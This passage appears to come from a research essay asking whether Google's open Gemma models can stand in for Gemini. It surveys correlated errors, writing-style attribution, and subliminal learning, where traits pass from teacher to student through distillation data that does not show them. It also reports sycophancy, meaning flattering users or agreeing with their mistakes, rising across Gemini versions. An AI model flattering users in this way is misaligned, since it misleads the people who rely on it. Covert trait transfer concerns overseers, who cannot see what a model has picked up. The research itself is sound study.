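Gemini models from the same months don't seem to have changed as much. *the word upset makes models act upset*, an informal experiment, told models that they could call the user by a different name if they were upset. Google's models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, escalated fastest and sounded the most distressed. This test differs from the rejection test, and suggesting to a model that it might be upset invites it to act that way. Someone would have to run the same test on both families to confirm that they have diverged. If they have, a researcher who studied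 only Gemma 4 would wrongly conclude that Google had solved the problem in Gemini too.

### Mistakes and flattery

For most other behaviour, the first question is how alike unrelated models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the results of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

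| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement between two models | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Extra agreement if one company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

Sharing a developer therefore makes a real but small difference, and on HELM, accuracy matters much more. When both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average, the researchers' formula adds 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 13.5 points, six times as much as a shared developer adds. Two accurate models from rival companies can easily make more similar mistakes than a weak and a strong model from Google. These are averages over many companies, so Gemma and Gemini could be closer than most.

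Models from different companies also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Even a correlation of 0.75 between Gemma's errors and Gemini's would be no higher than the one between GPT-4o's and Gemini's.

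Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes, differs between versions of Gemini. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) covers 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants. When the models were not told to resist false premises, their average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Gemma 3 came out in the same month as Gemini 2.5 Pro but has closer links to Gemini 2.0. Its sycophancy could match one generation well and the other poorly, so any claim that Gemma resembles Gemini has to name the version.

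### Writing style as a clue to the teacher

AI models can now often tell which company's model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The best three named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They associated Gemini with stacked adjectives, stock phrases and invented quotations.

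Their mistakes are more useful for judging Gemma. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. One of the three had correctly attributed 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and the change in style would make sense if Moonshot used a different teacher model for K3.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) provides a cleaner test because it includes models with a known teacher. Other developers had trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the outputs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A classifier choosing among GPT, Claude and Gemini attributed 76.0% of the larger model's texts and 63.3% of the smaller one's to Gemini, compared with about a third expected from random guessing.

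These students came from another company, with different pre-training and no access to Google's reward models. So if Gemma writes like Gemini, imitation alone could explain it, without any shared human feedback. The method could still help identify the teachers Google hasn't named. A researcher could give the same prompts to Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 and several rivals, and check whether Gemma is closer to Gemini than Gemma's pre-trained version is.

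Many stylistic habits are too common across models to show whether Gemma behaves like Gemini. *Antislop* (2025) listed each model's most overused words in creative writing, and "flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists. *FAID* (2025) found almost the same word frequencies in 500 scientific abstracts from each of three Gemini models, but a fair comparison would also need abstracts from rival models. On NC-Bench's *"Not X but Y" pattern overuse*, a leaderboard for a single cliché, the larger Gemma 3 scored 83.3%, next to GPT-5.1 at 83.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 96.2%, so the two Gemini models were further apart than Gemma was from either.

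### What a student inherits from its teacher

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model even from data that doesn't plainly show it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that the effect depends mainly on a shared starting model, as the researchers didn't observe it when teacher and student came from different ones.

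A simplified version of their theory explains why the start might matter. Suppose both models begin with the same parameters θ₀ and fine-tuning moves the teacher by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. Let the matrix *J* describe how a small change in each parameter changes the model's output on some prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with a learning rate proportional to η, its parameters move by:

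$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The product can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, even if the prompt has nothing to do with owls. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from a different point, because it then has a different *J* and its output differs from the teacher's for many reasons besides the owl training.

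In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. They trained small Pythia and OLMo models on number sequences and counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in those students' probability of naming the animal.

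| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Other results with different teacher and student models are weaker still. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), training a Qwen student on an OLMo teacher's numbers did not make it name cats, dogs or tigers more often. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found the effect when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was both teacher and student. They argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model,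 and disappears when all the parameters are trained. Tang and colleagues did get the effect with full training in Pythia, so that claim is still in dispute.

Gemma and Gemini almost certainly have different starting weights, because Google pre-trains Gemma separately and models with different dimensions can't share weights. If Gemini had written only mathematics solutions for Gemma, those solutions would probably have passed on little of Gemini's character.

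But Google has also used on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The trait is less hidden here, because the teacher gives animal words a higher probability even when the text doesn't contain any. In one version of the experiment, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect. A teacher that tends to apologise could pass that on in the same way, through the probability it gives to "sorry" in an ordinary reply.

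Two details of the experiments make this less certain for Gemma. The smallest Pythia model learned little from larger teachers, and Gemma is a small student with a large teacher. The traits tested were also simple preferences for animals, trees and colours, which may pass from teacher to student more easily than a way of handling criticism.

Gemma 3 could have learned to express distress without a hidden channel. If the teacher's example conversations included grovelling apologies, Gemma would have learned them from the text. The Gemma Team doesn't describe any filter aimed at excessive apologies.

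### Gemma as a research stand-in

Researchers use Gemma mainly because they can do things with it that Google doesn't allow with Gemini. Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma with its pre-trained version, retrained it and measured signs of emotion in its inner layers. They present the two families side by side because the models behaved similarly in these tests, but say they couldn't try the remedy on Gemini or study its pre-trained versions. *Gemma Gets Help* tests another training method as a remedy, also on Gemma.

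Other researchers use Gemma to represent language models in general. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 46 models with 142 people on everyday questions, such as whether soup on the table warms up when someone turns on the stove. Their main example is a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, whose pattern of errors was the closest to people's. In open models, they could change individual neurons and see the answers change. Gemma got 61% of the questions right, compared with 71% for people and 87% for GPT-5.2, whose errors were less like people's than Gemma's. A mechanism that makes Gemma err like a person may therefore matter less in a model that makes fewer such errors.

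Google's researchers, unlike outsiders, can choose whether to run an experiment on Gemma or Gemini. Their published experiments with BOND and WARP, which tested whether the methods worked, used Gemma. The interpretability team ran its experiment on Gemini because it wanted to know which stage of training gave that model its safety behaviour.

### The case for using Gemma as a proxy

The distress study suggests that Gemma is a better open-weight substitute for Gemini than its rivals are. Gemma showed distress, as Gemini does, but a researcher who had used Qwen or OLMo instead would have predicted that Gemini stays calm. Google has since named Gemini 3 as a source of synthetic data for Gemma 4.

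How much a finding in Gemma should change a belief about Gemini depends on how specific the trait is to Google:

$$\frac{P(\text{Gemini has it}\mid\text{Gemma has it})}{P(\text{Gemini lacks it}\mid\text{Gemma has it})}=\frac{P(\text{Gemini has it})}{P(\text{Gemini lacks it})}\times\frac{P(\text{Gemma has it}\mid\text{Gemini has it})}{P(\text{Gemma has it}\mid\text{Gemini lacks it})}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that Gemini has some flaw, or odds of 1 to 4. If Gemma would have the flaw 80% of the time when Gemini does and 20% of the time when Gemini doesn't, finding it in Gemma multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the chance to 50%. If the flaw is a habit that almost every chatbot has, such as overusing "flickered", Gemma would almost certainly have it even if Gemini didn't, so finding it in Gemma barely changes the odds.

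Nobody knows the real values of that fraction. Distress is one trait, and people noticed it in Gemini before Soligo and colleagues measured it in Gemma, so the Gemma result was not a blind prediction. An unbiased estimate would require choosing a list of traits in advance and testing both families and several rivals on all of them. The distress results also show that inferring Gemini's behavior from Gemma's can correctly identify a problem but get its size wrong, by a factor of 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

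### The case for treating Gemma as a separately tuned derivative

On this view, Gemma is a product with its own rewards and history, and what it takes from Gemini is mostly technical. Google describes a critic in Gemini's safety training but not in Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 appears to have lost a habit that Gemini kept. Gemma can also outperform Gemini. On *ITBench-AA*, a test of diagnosing faults in computer systems, the largest Gemma 4 scored 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30%. A few hundred comparisons can remove a conspicuous trait, so even with a shared teacher, a given behaviour may not survive the student's own training.

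Much of this argument would also count against using one Gemini model to study another. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed high frustration almost five times as often as 2.5 Pro, and sycophancy rose from one Gemini generation to the next. Researchers test both Flash and Pro, and don't dismiss results from Flash as uninformative about Pro.

Researchers can check much of what Gemma suggests about Gemini in the same way. They can find a behaviour in Gemma, work out which prompts trigger it, and send those prompts to Gemini through Google's paid service. This costs little and corrects errors about how often Gemini shows the behaviour, although any filters may still affect the results. It can't confirm a cause. If Soligo and colleagues had traced Gemma's distress to one batch of human comparisons, matching replies from Gemini wouldn't show whether Gemini had learned from the same batch, from a teacher model,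 or from different raters who also favoured apologies.
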